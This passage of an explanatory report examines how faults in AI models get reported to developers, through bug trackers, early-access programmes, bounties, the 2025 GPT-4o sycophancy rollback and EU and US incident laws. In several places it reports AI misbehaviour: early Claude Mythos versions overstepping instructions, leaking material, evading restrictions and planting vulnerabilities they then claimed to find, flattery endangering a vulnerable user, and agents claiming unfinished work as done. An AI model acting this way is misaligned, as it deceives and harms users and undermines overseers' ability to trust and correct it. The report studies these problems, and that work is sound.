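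Chen and colleagues sorted 2,364 of the questions into 26 kinds of difficulty. Fitting a model into a custom application accounted for 17.0 percent of them, including a case much like the false refund. A deployer had built a chatbot that answered questions from documents about schools. When a user asked about a particular student's curriculum, the bot used the curriculum of an unrelated school and said that the student went there. The deployer posted the prompt and noted that the bot answered correctly without the earlier conversation. This is a good report of model behaviour and includes a clue to the cause, but anyone who reads only the percentages will see it as an integration problem.

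### Reports written by AI

A full and careful report used to suggest that someone had put effort into it, but a model can now write one in seconds. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found signs of AI involvement in 0.7 percent of those from 2024 and 8.3 percent of those from the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the study could count only reports where the discussion revealed AI involvement. Apart from the Linux kernel, the sample includes only projects with 500 to 4,000 issues, which excludes Claude Code's tracker.

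Among the AI-involved reports, 50.7 percent were rated highly complete, compared with 33.8 percent of the others. But within the same project and quarter, maintainers were no more likely to confirm the AI-involved reports. Across all the reports, the more complete ones were still more likely to be valid, so completeness remains a useful sign, but the extra completeness that came with AI involvement did not make a bug more likely to be real.

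The odds that maintainers would confirm a bug were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the problem, while AI help with writing the report made no clear difference. Maintainers rejected 23.5 percent of the test cases that AI produced, against 5.1 percent of other test cases, although the AI figure is based on only 34 examples.

According to Bennée, AI agents fill in QEMU's templates well and usually supply a test case, which is more than many people do, but they also add long explanations. One report ran to nearly 4,000 words, and it was still hard to tell whether the problem was serious. One account filed 120 plausible issues within minutes. The maintainers have had to debate how much time to spend on such reports, since some may be genuine.

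One answer is to check reports before sending them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six projects. Without such checks, maintainers may stop responding. In the study by Liu and colleagues, maintainers replied within 30 days to fewer than a fifth of the reports about bugs found by AI.

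These findings apply only partly to complaints about models. AI found about half of its bugs by reading source code, which can't uncover a false refund message. If the programmer asked Claude to write up the false test result, he would get a tidy issue with a confident theory of the cause. Maintainers rejected 59.5 percent of the technical claims that were openly AI-generated, though they also rejected 54.7 percent of the rest. A count of how often Claude Code reports results for tests it never ran would be more useful than the theory.

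## Early-access customers and expert testers

Feedback forms and public trackers collect complaints about models that people already use. In an early-access programme, chosen customers or experts try a model before its general release and report on it. If the customer-service company joined one, its engineer might find the false refund message before the release, and she would probably know whom to tell.

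### Who gets in and on what terms

OpenAI opened a programme for outside safety researchers in December 2024. According to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, researchers had until 10 January 2025 to apply to examine its next frontier models, for example by building evaluations or demonstrating how a model could cause serious harm. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), they could use the models only for safety research, and OpenAI could withdraw features without notice and did not guarantee a minimum period of access. Researchers did not have to give feedback, but OpenAI could use any they gave without restriction.

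OpenAI presented this work as an addition to its formal safety testing and did not explain how a researcher's finding could delay a launch. It says a little more about Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that makes its models easier for vetted security specialists to use. OpenAI expects to adjust the programme's safeguards based on what it learns from early participants.

Google recruits some testers from the public. In 2026 it invited "power users" of its Gemini chat app to apply for a limited number of places in a trusted-tester programme, according to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*. The form asked about applicants' professions, how often they used AI and which competing assistants they had tried. These users give articulate feedback, but they also know how to get a good answer out of a chatbot. They may rephrase a question, which a less experienced customer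 would not know to do, without noticing that the first answer was wrong.

Companies that build on Google Cloud can try unfinished models as preview products. Unless Google agrees otherwise in writing, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow only evaluation and testing, and customers may not disclose a model's output to third parties. Under those rules, the customer-service company could test a new model on invented refund requests but could not let it answer the shop's customers. It might not be allowed to show the shop a bad answer either. Google exempts a long list of models on its agent platform, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so deployers can put those previews into service and report how they behave in real use, but end users may then be talking to a model that Google does not yet consider ready for general release.

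Google does not usually seem to require reports either. In an agreement for US government buyers, feedback is optional, and Google may use it without obligation to the customer. A tester who sends no feedback may have found no problems or may never have used the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

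In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after each had met security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic picked organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose whom to protect, but it does not favour organisations that would be good at noticing odd behaviour in a model. In October, Anthropic began moving the members into one tier of a larger programme that security professionals can apply to.

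Partners signed agreements with confidentiality protections, which Anthropic says the partners had asked for. Gizmodo reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer objected, saying no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic loosened the rules in May. A spokesperson said that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement and that the company now supported partners in sharing their findings, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026). The Next Web reports in *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* that partners can now inform regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, subject to the norms of responsible disclosure.

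All of this concerns flaws that the model finds in software. In its announcements of April, May and June, Anthropic did not mention any duty for partners to report misbehaviour by the model itself, or make clear whether they may publish accounts of it. A bank whose copy of Mythos had ignored an instruction would have had good reason to tell Anthropic, because it would want a fix, but much less reason to tell anyone else.

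According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety and capability report on the model, outside partners reported no serious alignment-related incidents during small-scale pilot use. Anthropic's own staff, who began using an early version on 24 February, saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with versions before the final one. When a researcher asked one version to stop a particular evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Anthropic had also given some of these earlier versions to outside pilot users, but they reported nothing comparable.

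The most likely explanation is that the pilot was small and the behaviour rare. Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single outputs from the model). At that rate, a pilot that produced 5,000 completions would contain fewer than 0.5 such attempts on average. Anthropic's staff also gave the model wide access to their systems and supervised it less closely than earlier models, so it had more opportunities to do damage. The monitoring could also find incidents that no employee had complained about, whereas a partner's report depended on someone noticing the problem and deciding to write.

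One of the rarest behaviours occurred in the kind of work the partners were doing. When Anthropic asked earlier versions to find vulnerabilities, they occasionally inserted one into an isolated copy of the code and then presented it as if it had been there all along. Clearly dishonest behaviour of this sort appeared in fewer than one in 500,000 completions, and Anthropic saw no clear case in the final version. A partner that checked such a finding against its original code would not find the flaw, and might well record an ordinary false positive. As with the refund, the partner would have to compare the model's actions with its claim to detect the dishonesty.

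The partners' published results are about the model's capabilities. The May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, with a false positive rate that its team considered better than that of human testers. The update includes no partner's account of the model misbehaving. A post about software security would not necessarily include one, but without such accounts the programme's public record is of little help in judging the model's conduct.

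### How testers' findings reach the release decision

Anthropic had a small group test Mythos's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders approved internal use. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that its automated tester had trouble simulating very long work sessions, that rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find, and that the short window had drawn attention to the most blatant failures. It also described a conflict between limiting access to a few people and seeing the model in varied settings. Every early-access programme faces this conflict, because the restrictions that make an unfinished model safer to try also reduce the chance of finding its problems.

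Anthropic adjusted the model's training at several points in response to incidents reported from internal use. It still urged partners not to use the final version where a reckless action could cause harm that would be hard to reverse. The main advantage of learning about a problem before general release is that Anthropic can correct it in training, before it reaches what may be thousands of deployers' products.

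The influence of outside customers is harder to see. Anthropic lists feedback from internal and external pilot use among the evidence for its alignment assessment, and its June 2026 system card also includes a section on pilot reports. But it attributes the decision to restrict Mythos to hacking skills it found in its own testing. The system card sums up the outside partners' reports in one sentence.

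### Which problems invited customers miss

A deployer with early access can try the model with its real prompt and tools and answer the developer's questions about what went wrong. If the refund agent misbehaved in a pilot, a researcher at the developer could ask the deployer's engineer to change one line of the prompt and try again that afternoon. An exchange through a support desk would be much slower.

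But a short pilot can easily miss an infrequent error. The refund agent in the earlier example report made its false claim in 0.4 percent of chats with a queued refund. If the company's pilot included 200 such chats, there would be a 45 percent chance that none contained the error. Even if one did, the customer might not notice the missing money until after the pilot ended.

Commercial ties may also affect what customers report. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, three of the eleven Glasswing launch partners, run cloud platforms through which participants can buy access to Mythos. They have good reason to report a serious fault privately, because it would harm their own customers, but little reason to publicise it. Smaller customers may worry that they will lose their place in the next programme if they get a reputation for complaining. There is no public evidence that a developer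 has excluded anyone for this reason, but customers could hold back without being threatened.

Early access also supplies material for publicity. Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5 presented feedback from customers who had run their own tests on the model. A launch page is advertising, so it is unlikely to include complaints. Publicity also affects what gets tested, because a customer who hopes to appear on the page is likely to choose an impressive task that the previous model could not manage, such as rewriting a large codebase, rather than routine work such as handling refund requests.

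A developer could reduce these biases by picking some testers at random from ordinary customers and asking them all the same questions, including how many cases they checked. It could also ask them to rerun cases where they had seen the previous model fail. Even then, customers would mainly be building products, unlike independent evaluators with employee-like access, whose job is to look for problems.

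### Bounties for reports of model behaviour

Developers also pay outsiders for certain reports. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for reports of harmful actions by its own agents, leaks of its proprietary information and ways around its account controls (OpenAI, 2026). A prompt injection must work at least 50 percent of the time to qualify. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show plausible and material harm. The programme excludes jailbreaks and does not pay for getting a model to be rude or to repeat information anyone could find with a search engine.

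The refund engineer would probably earn nothing, because the programme covers OpenAI's own products and her company built the agent. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm, but only if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A missing permission check meets that condition, but a model's tendency to turn "queued" into "complete" in 0.4 percent of chats may not.

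Other bounties are narrower still. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety set. Anthropic first ran an invite-only programme that rewarded reports of safety issues in its released models, then turned to universal jailbreaks. In a later round, it asked researchers to break safety classifiers it had not yet deployed. Google's AI rewards can reach $30,000 with bonuses, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, but the programme excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations.

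These limits make bounties easier to run. The developer can check whether a prompt gets ten answers, so it knows whom to pay. Anyone can get a false statement out of a model by asking often enough, so a bounty for each one would mostly reward persistence. But with these limits, most of the money goes towards finding ways to misuse or hijack a model, and very little towards finding out how it fails people who use it as intended. A developer could pay instead for good evaluations of harmful behaviour under realistic conditions.

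### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it once overruled the doubts of its testers, who were its own employees, and gave more weight to ratings from ChatGPT users. No deployers were involved, but a developer faces a similar choice when it hears from a few worried customers and many contented ones.

OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to the model GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it was more inclined to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts a case in which a user reported that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals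 through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth so clearly.

By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Part of the cause was how OpenAI had used feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals might measure whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

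An invented example shows how that can go wrong. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal based on users' ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the frank answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. If they count for half, the frank answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though only the weighting has changed.

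OpenAI has not published the actual weights of its reward signals. It initially concluded that several changes, including the new signal from user ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The ratings are therefore a plausible contributor, but OpenAI did not show that they caused the problem by themselves.

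#### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs on fixed sets of prompts before launch, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing its results with the old version's. These users seemed to like the new version.

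The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it partly measured thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval. Testing more users would have measured their preference more precisely, but it would not have shown whether flattery was good for them. If 55 percent of raters prefer the flattering version, for example, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 ratings and about 0.3 with 100,000.

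The employees who tried the model by hand judged whether it behaved as OpenAI's published guidelines say it should. Some said it felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The update had good metrics, and OpenAI launched it despite these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they feel uneasy about every new version, letting them block launches would stop nearly all of them. A vague complaint is still a good reason to run a more specific test. OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations bothered them, written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, and counted how often the old and new versions agreed. That would have taken much less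 time than the investigation that followed the launch.

If 48 of 50 early-access customers prefer a new model and two report that it has become too quick to reassure people, the developer should ask those two for transcripts rather than average the fifty opinions. It should then test for the behaviour in the other customers' settings, since those customers may not have looked for it.

#### What became of the promised changes

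In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account on 2 May added several commitments, some of which outsiders can check more easily than others.

| What OpenAI promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | Little, unless OpenAI discloses a launch that it blocked |
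| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in some cases, for users who want to give feedback before launch | Whether OpenAI invites users to one |
| Give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing | Almost nothing |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and better measure whether models follow the published guidelines | Any results that OpenAI publishes |
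| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | The release notes |

Three months later, four former US government technology officials investigated what had happened and published their findings in Georgetown Law's brief. They concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had carried out its corrective actions. The company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

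The alpha phase would have been the most useful of these changes for people outside OpenAI, because it would have let them report a problem before launch. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever ran one. The company promised it only "in some cases", so OpenAI could skip it for any given update without breaking the promise. Volunteers would also have had some of the same biases as the people in the A/B test. If OpenAI had asked them only whether they liked the new GPT-4o, many would probably have said yes.

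## Reports that the law requires

Using a feedback button, opening a public issue and joining an early-access programme are all voluntary. Laws in the European Union, California and New York make some reports about AI compulsory, but most of these reports go to governments. None of the laws would require the customer-service company to tell the developer about the false refund message.

### Three companies and one fault

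The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed reporting rules for high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Customer service is not on the list, so a different example is needed to show how the rules work.

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a developer's model, and an employer uses it to screen job applications. One week the tool fails to open applications submitted through the accessible version of the form, which blind applicants use, but reports that it has scored every application. This is the same kind of error as the false refund message, but here it has kept disabled people from being considered for a job.

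Under the Act, the developer is the provider of the general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of the recruitment tool that contains it, and the employer is the tool's deployer. To the developer, the software firm is also a deployer, but the Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems fall on the employer. The employer's reports therefore go to the software firm.

### From the employer to the software firm

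Article 26 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the employer to monitor the tool and, "where relevant", inform the software firm. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool. It must also tell the firm or its distributor, and the national authority that supervises such products, without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

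A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The recruitment fault could well qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, since EU law forbids employers to discriminate against disabled applicants. If the employer noticed the fault before it affected anyone, the employer would probably still have to pass on the information as "relevant", but the Act leaves the employer to judge what is relevant.

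The employer must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months if it controls them. If a rejected applicant complains after five weeks, the employer should still have a record of what the tool did, even if the developer has deleted its copy.

Article 72 requires the software firm to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use, including data that deployers may provide. Article 73 requires the firm to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The firm must report as soon as it finds that the tool caused or probably caused the incident, and normally within 15 days. It can send an incomplete report first.

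The firm must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before it tells the authority, it must not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A firm that uses a model through an API can't fully guarantee that the tool will stay the same, because the developer may change or withdraw the model in the meantime.

### Which of these duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), Article 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to recruitment tools and other systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

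Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026 because the regulation did not postpone them. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, and without them it is hard to tell which companies the two articles bind today. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had also not published its final guidance on Article 73 by July 2026.

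Some products may stay outside the rules for years. If the software firm starts selling its tool before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the firm significantly changes the tool's design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change. If it does, most AI products will come under the rules fairly soon, because firms often replace their models.

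### From the software firm to the developer

Articles 26, 72 and 73 do not require the software firm to tell the developer anything. The firm may want to, since it can't inspect the model to find out why it reported scoring files it never opened. But the firm could instead add a check that counts the opened files, report the correction to the authority and close the case.

Between these two companies, the Act mostly requires the developer to inform the software firm. For example, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation that developers give to companies building on their models. The software firm receives this information but does not have to report back what it learns from using the model.

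The developer might still hear of the incident through the Commission. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The office could ask the developer about the recruitment fault, but Article 73 does not require it to.

If the developer had built the recruitment tool itself, the employer would have to report directly to the developer, which would usually send its own report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

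#### What the developer must report

*Article 55* separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. Enforcement began in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

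Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, sets deadlines that largely match those for high-risk systems:

| What happened | Provider of a high-risk system, under Article 73 | Developer that has signed the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
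| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying itself to outside computers | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The developer's deadline runs from the day it learns that its model was involved. If the software firm doesn't tell the developer about the recruitment fault, the developer may never have to report it. A developer that wanted to file fewer reports would therefore have a reason to avoid asking its customers about faults.

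The code partly counters this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". A developer must therefore publicise a channel it has, but is not clearly required to create one. The code lists feedback collection, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms as ways to monitor a model after release, but signatories only have to take these examples into account.

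The code requires a developer's final report on an incident to include an analysis of the root cause, with the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any related pattern of near misses. The developer of the model in the recruitment tool would need the employer's and the software firm's records for much of this. The code's introduction, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, says that such information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer hears of an incident. It concludes that developers should keep records before anything goes wrong, but they can't do this for information that only their customers hold.

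Companies that build on a model can also complain to the European Commission about its developer. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a form for reporting breaches of the developer's legal duties, such as missing documentation. A false statement by the model is not in itself a breach, and complaints go to the Commission rather than to people who could retrain the model.

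### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is death or bodily injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model, and the second is death or bodily injury caused by the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls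 or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Its definitions closely follow California's.

Both laws require the company that trained the model to report, and neither requires a deployer to report anything to a developer. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, so a deployer could do this voluntarily.

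### The refund message under each law

The EU's rules for high-risk systems would not require the customer-service company to report the false refund message, because a refund agent is not a high-risk system. The July 2026 regulation further supports this by stating that AI meant only for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience does not perform a safety function.

The developer would not have to report it under Article 55 either, because making twelve customers wait nine days for the price of a kettle does not seriously harm their property. The code also requires developers to gather information about a model's propensities, which could include a tendency to report unfinished work as finished, but only to assess systemic risks. It does not require deployers to supply that information.

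California and New York would not require a report of the message, because it injured nobody and misled a customer rather than the developer. They also would not require one if the agent had deliberately hidden the failed refund from the customer-service company's monitoring, although alignment researchers would find that far more interesting than a careless sentence. California's rule on deception concerns the developer's controls, not the deployer's.

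### Should the thresholds be lower?

Lawmakers base most of these thresholds on harm that has already happened. Alignment researchers want to know what a model tends to do, and a model may show a worrying tendency many times before anyone is hurt. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview published internal material against its user's wishes, the consequences were apparently minor. A model that ignored its user's wishes in the same way could do serious damage if it had access to a hospital's systems.

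Thresholds based on single incidents also miss small harms that add up. Suppose companies use a model to handle 10 million queued refunds a year, worth 40 euros each, and it wrongly confirms 0.4 percent of them. It would mislead 40,000 customers about 1.6 million euros in total, yet no company would see an incident serious enough to report. The EU's two-day rule for widespread infringements (roughly, breaches of EU law that harm people in several countries) comes closest to covering such cases, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

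The best argument for lower thresholds is that a legal duty would give deployers a reason to report faults they have already worked around. It would also help bring in reports while the logs still exist. If a model's false claims to have finished a task lead to serious harm one time in a thousand, a law that requires reports only after such harm leaves the other 999 cases to voluntary reporting.

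However, regulators could not read that many reports. In 2025 the chairs who led the code's drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Even a unit of that size would struggle with as many reports as Claude Code's public tracker receives. Lower thresholds would also be harder to apply consistently. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) already identifies judging uniformly what counts as "serious" as a key difficulty, and companies would disagree even more about what counts as a misleading answer.

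A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for faults. If the customer-service company had to report every false refund message it found, it might decide not to search its logs for them. The code's introduction states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that would do little to reassure a deployer whose customers might sue. Even under a well-drafted duty, some cases would go unreported, just as doctors and hospitals fail to report many cases that the law requires them to.

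These objections are much stronger against reports to regulators than against reports to developers. A law could require deployers to tell the developer about a short list of behaviours, such as an agent getting around a restriction or claiming to have done something it had not. Deployers could send a count every three months, with the number of cases checked and a few transcripts with personal details removed. This would still take up small companies' time, and the developer might ignore the reports, but it would not overwhelm a regulator with minor complaints.

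The EU could try a mild version of this. The Commission must publish guidance on Article 72, with a voluntary template for monitoring plans, by 2 September 2027. The template could include a step for telling the model's developer whenever an investigation suggests that the model contributed to a problem, though the software firm would be free to leave that step out.

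## From complaint to cause

Once the refund engineer's report reaches the developer, someone there has to work out why the agent made a false statement. Retraining the model would be wasted effort if the shop's prompt caused the error, but if the model caused it, rewording that prompt would leave every other deployer exposed to the same problem.

### Narrowing down the cause

A single report rarely contains enough information to identify a cause, so it helps to group similar ones. The refund report might belong with one from an airline whose agent said a rebooking was complete when it was still pending, and one from a clinic whose agent confirmed an appointment that nobody had accepted. The three reports would be worded differently, but in each case the agent presented an unfinished action as finished.

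The developer then has to find out which model version, settings and prompt each deployer was using. If all the reports come from one version, an update may have made the model's behaviour worse.

Next, the developer tries to reproduce the error by sending the model the same input again. If the error recurs, the developer changes one component at a time. It might run the conversation on the previous model, then delete the line "always reassure the customer", then have the tool return "not yet paid" instead of "queued for approval". If it made all three changes at once and the error disappeared, it would not know which had helped.

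| Possible cause | What it would mean for the refund | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It turns "queued" into "complete" under many different prompts | Run the same requests on the previous version |
| Prompt | "Always reassure the customer" pushes it towards good news | Delete that line and nothing else |
| Rest of the harness | The tool wrongly returned "success", or the software dropped its result | Compare the text the model received with the payment records |
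| Serving system (the computers and software that run the model) | A fault corrupts some answers | Send identical requests through another platform |
| User's expectation | The shop approves every queued refund, so the message misled nobody | Ask the shop how it handles queued refunds |

Sometimes no single component is at fault. The line about reassurance may have been harmless with the old model and harmful with the new one. The developer could fairly blame either the line or the new model, and in practice it would probably ask which is easier to change. The shop can delete its line in a minute, but the developer can't find every similar line in other companies' prompts.

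### How many runs it takes

A model generates text partly at random, so the same input can produce a false statement once and a correct one the next time. Reproducing a reported error can therefore take many attempts.

Suppose the agent makes the false claim in 1 percent of runs. The chance of seeing no false claim in *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ, which is still 37 percent after 100 runs. The developer needs 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. For an error with a rate of 0.1 percent, that rises to 2,995 runs. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answers.

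The same arithmetic applies to checking a fix. If an error occurs in 0.4 percent of runs, like the refund agent's, a change that does nothing still has a 30 percent chance of being followed by 299 clean runs, which may falsely reassure the developer.

Comparing two versions takes even more runs. Suppose deployers complain that an update has raised an error rate from 1 to 2 percent, and the developer runs each version *n* times. Chance alone will make the two observed rates differ a little. The variance of an observed rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so the variance of the difference is (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/*n*, or 0.0295/*n*. The standard error, the typical size of the chance difference, is the square root of that.

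At 5 percent significance, the developer accepts a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, which means ignoring any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. It also wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of noticing a real doubling. For that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.01 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

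*n* = 2.80² × 0.0295 / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 runs per version

To test five suspected components separately against one baseline, the developer would need six versions with about 2,300 runs each, or about 14,000 runs in total. That is practical for a short refund chat, but a coding agent that works for half an hour at a time would need about 1,150 hours for each version.

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. Telling a 1 percent rate from a 10 percent rate takes only about 100 runs per version. The engineer can save the developer a great deal of work by finding conditions that make the error common. If the agent makes the false claim in half of the chats where a customer has already asked twice, five runs of such a chat give a 97 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

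### The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

Even a developer that controls the harness can take weeks to find a cause. Anthropic began investigating Claude Code in early March 2026 and published its findings on 23 April.

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD. On 2 April she filed an issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" in Claude Code's public tracker. The issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her evidence came from 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls.

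benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published a full analysis with the same figures and disclosed that Claude had written it from the programmer's own logs. It measured how the agent worked as well as how its user felt:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
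| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis blamed a cut in the model's thinking, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Between 5 and 12 March, the text of the thinking disappeared from the logs, but each block still carried a signature, a string of code. In the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the lengths of the two were closely correlated (0.971). Judging by the signatures, the median block had already shrunk from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. The analysis concluded that Anthropic was rationing thinking based on server load, and that hiding the text had made the cut invisible.

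#### The reply from staff

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team answered on the issue within days and copied the reply to the forum Hacker News as bcherny. Cherny wrote that the text was missing only because the display had changed, and that the change had no effect on how much the model thought. Someone analysing local logs might mistake hidden thinking for absent thinking.

That objection did not fully answer the argument, because the analysis had estimated the length of hidden thinking from the signatures and found that most of the drop happened before the text disappeared. But Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced thinking. On 9 February, Claude Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think. In early March, the team lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium, which it considered the best balance of intelligence,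 speed and cost for most users. Users saw a notice about the change and could reverse it.

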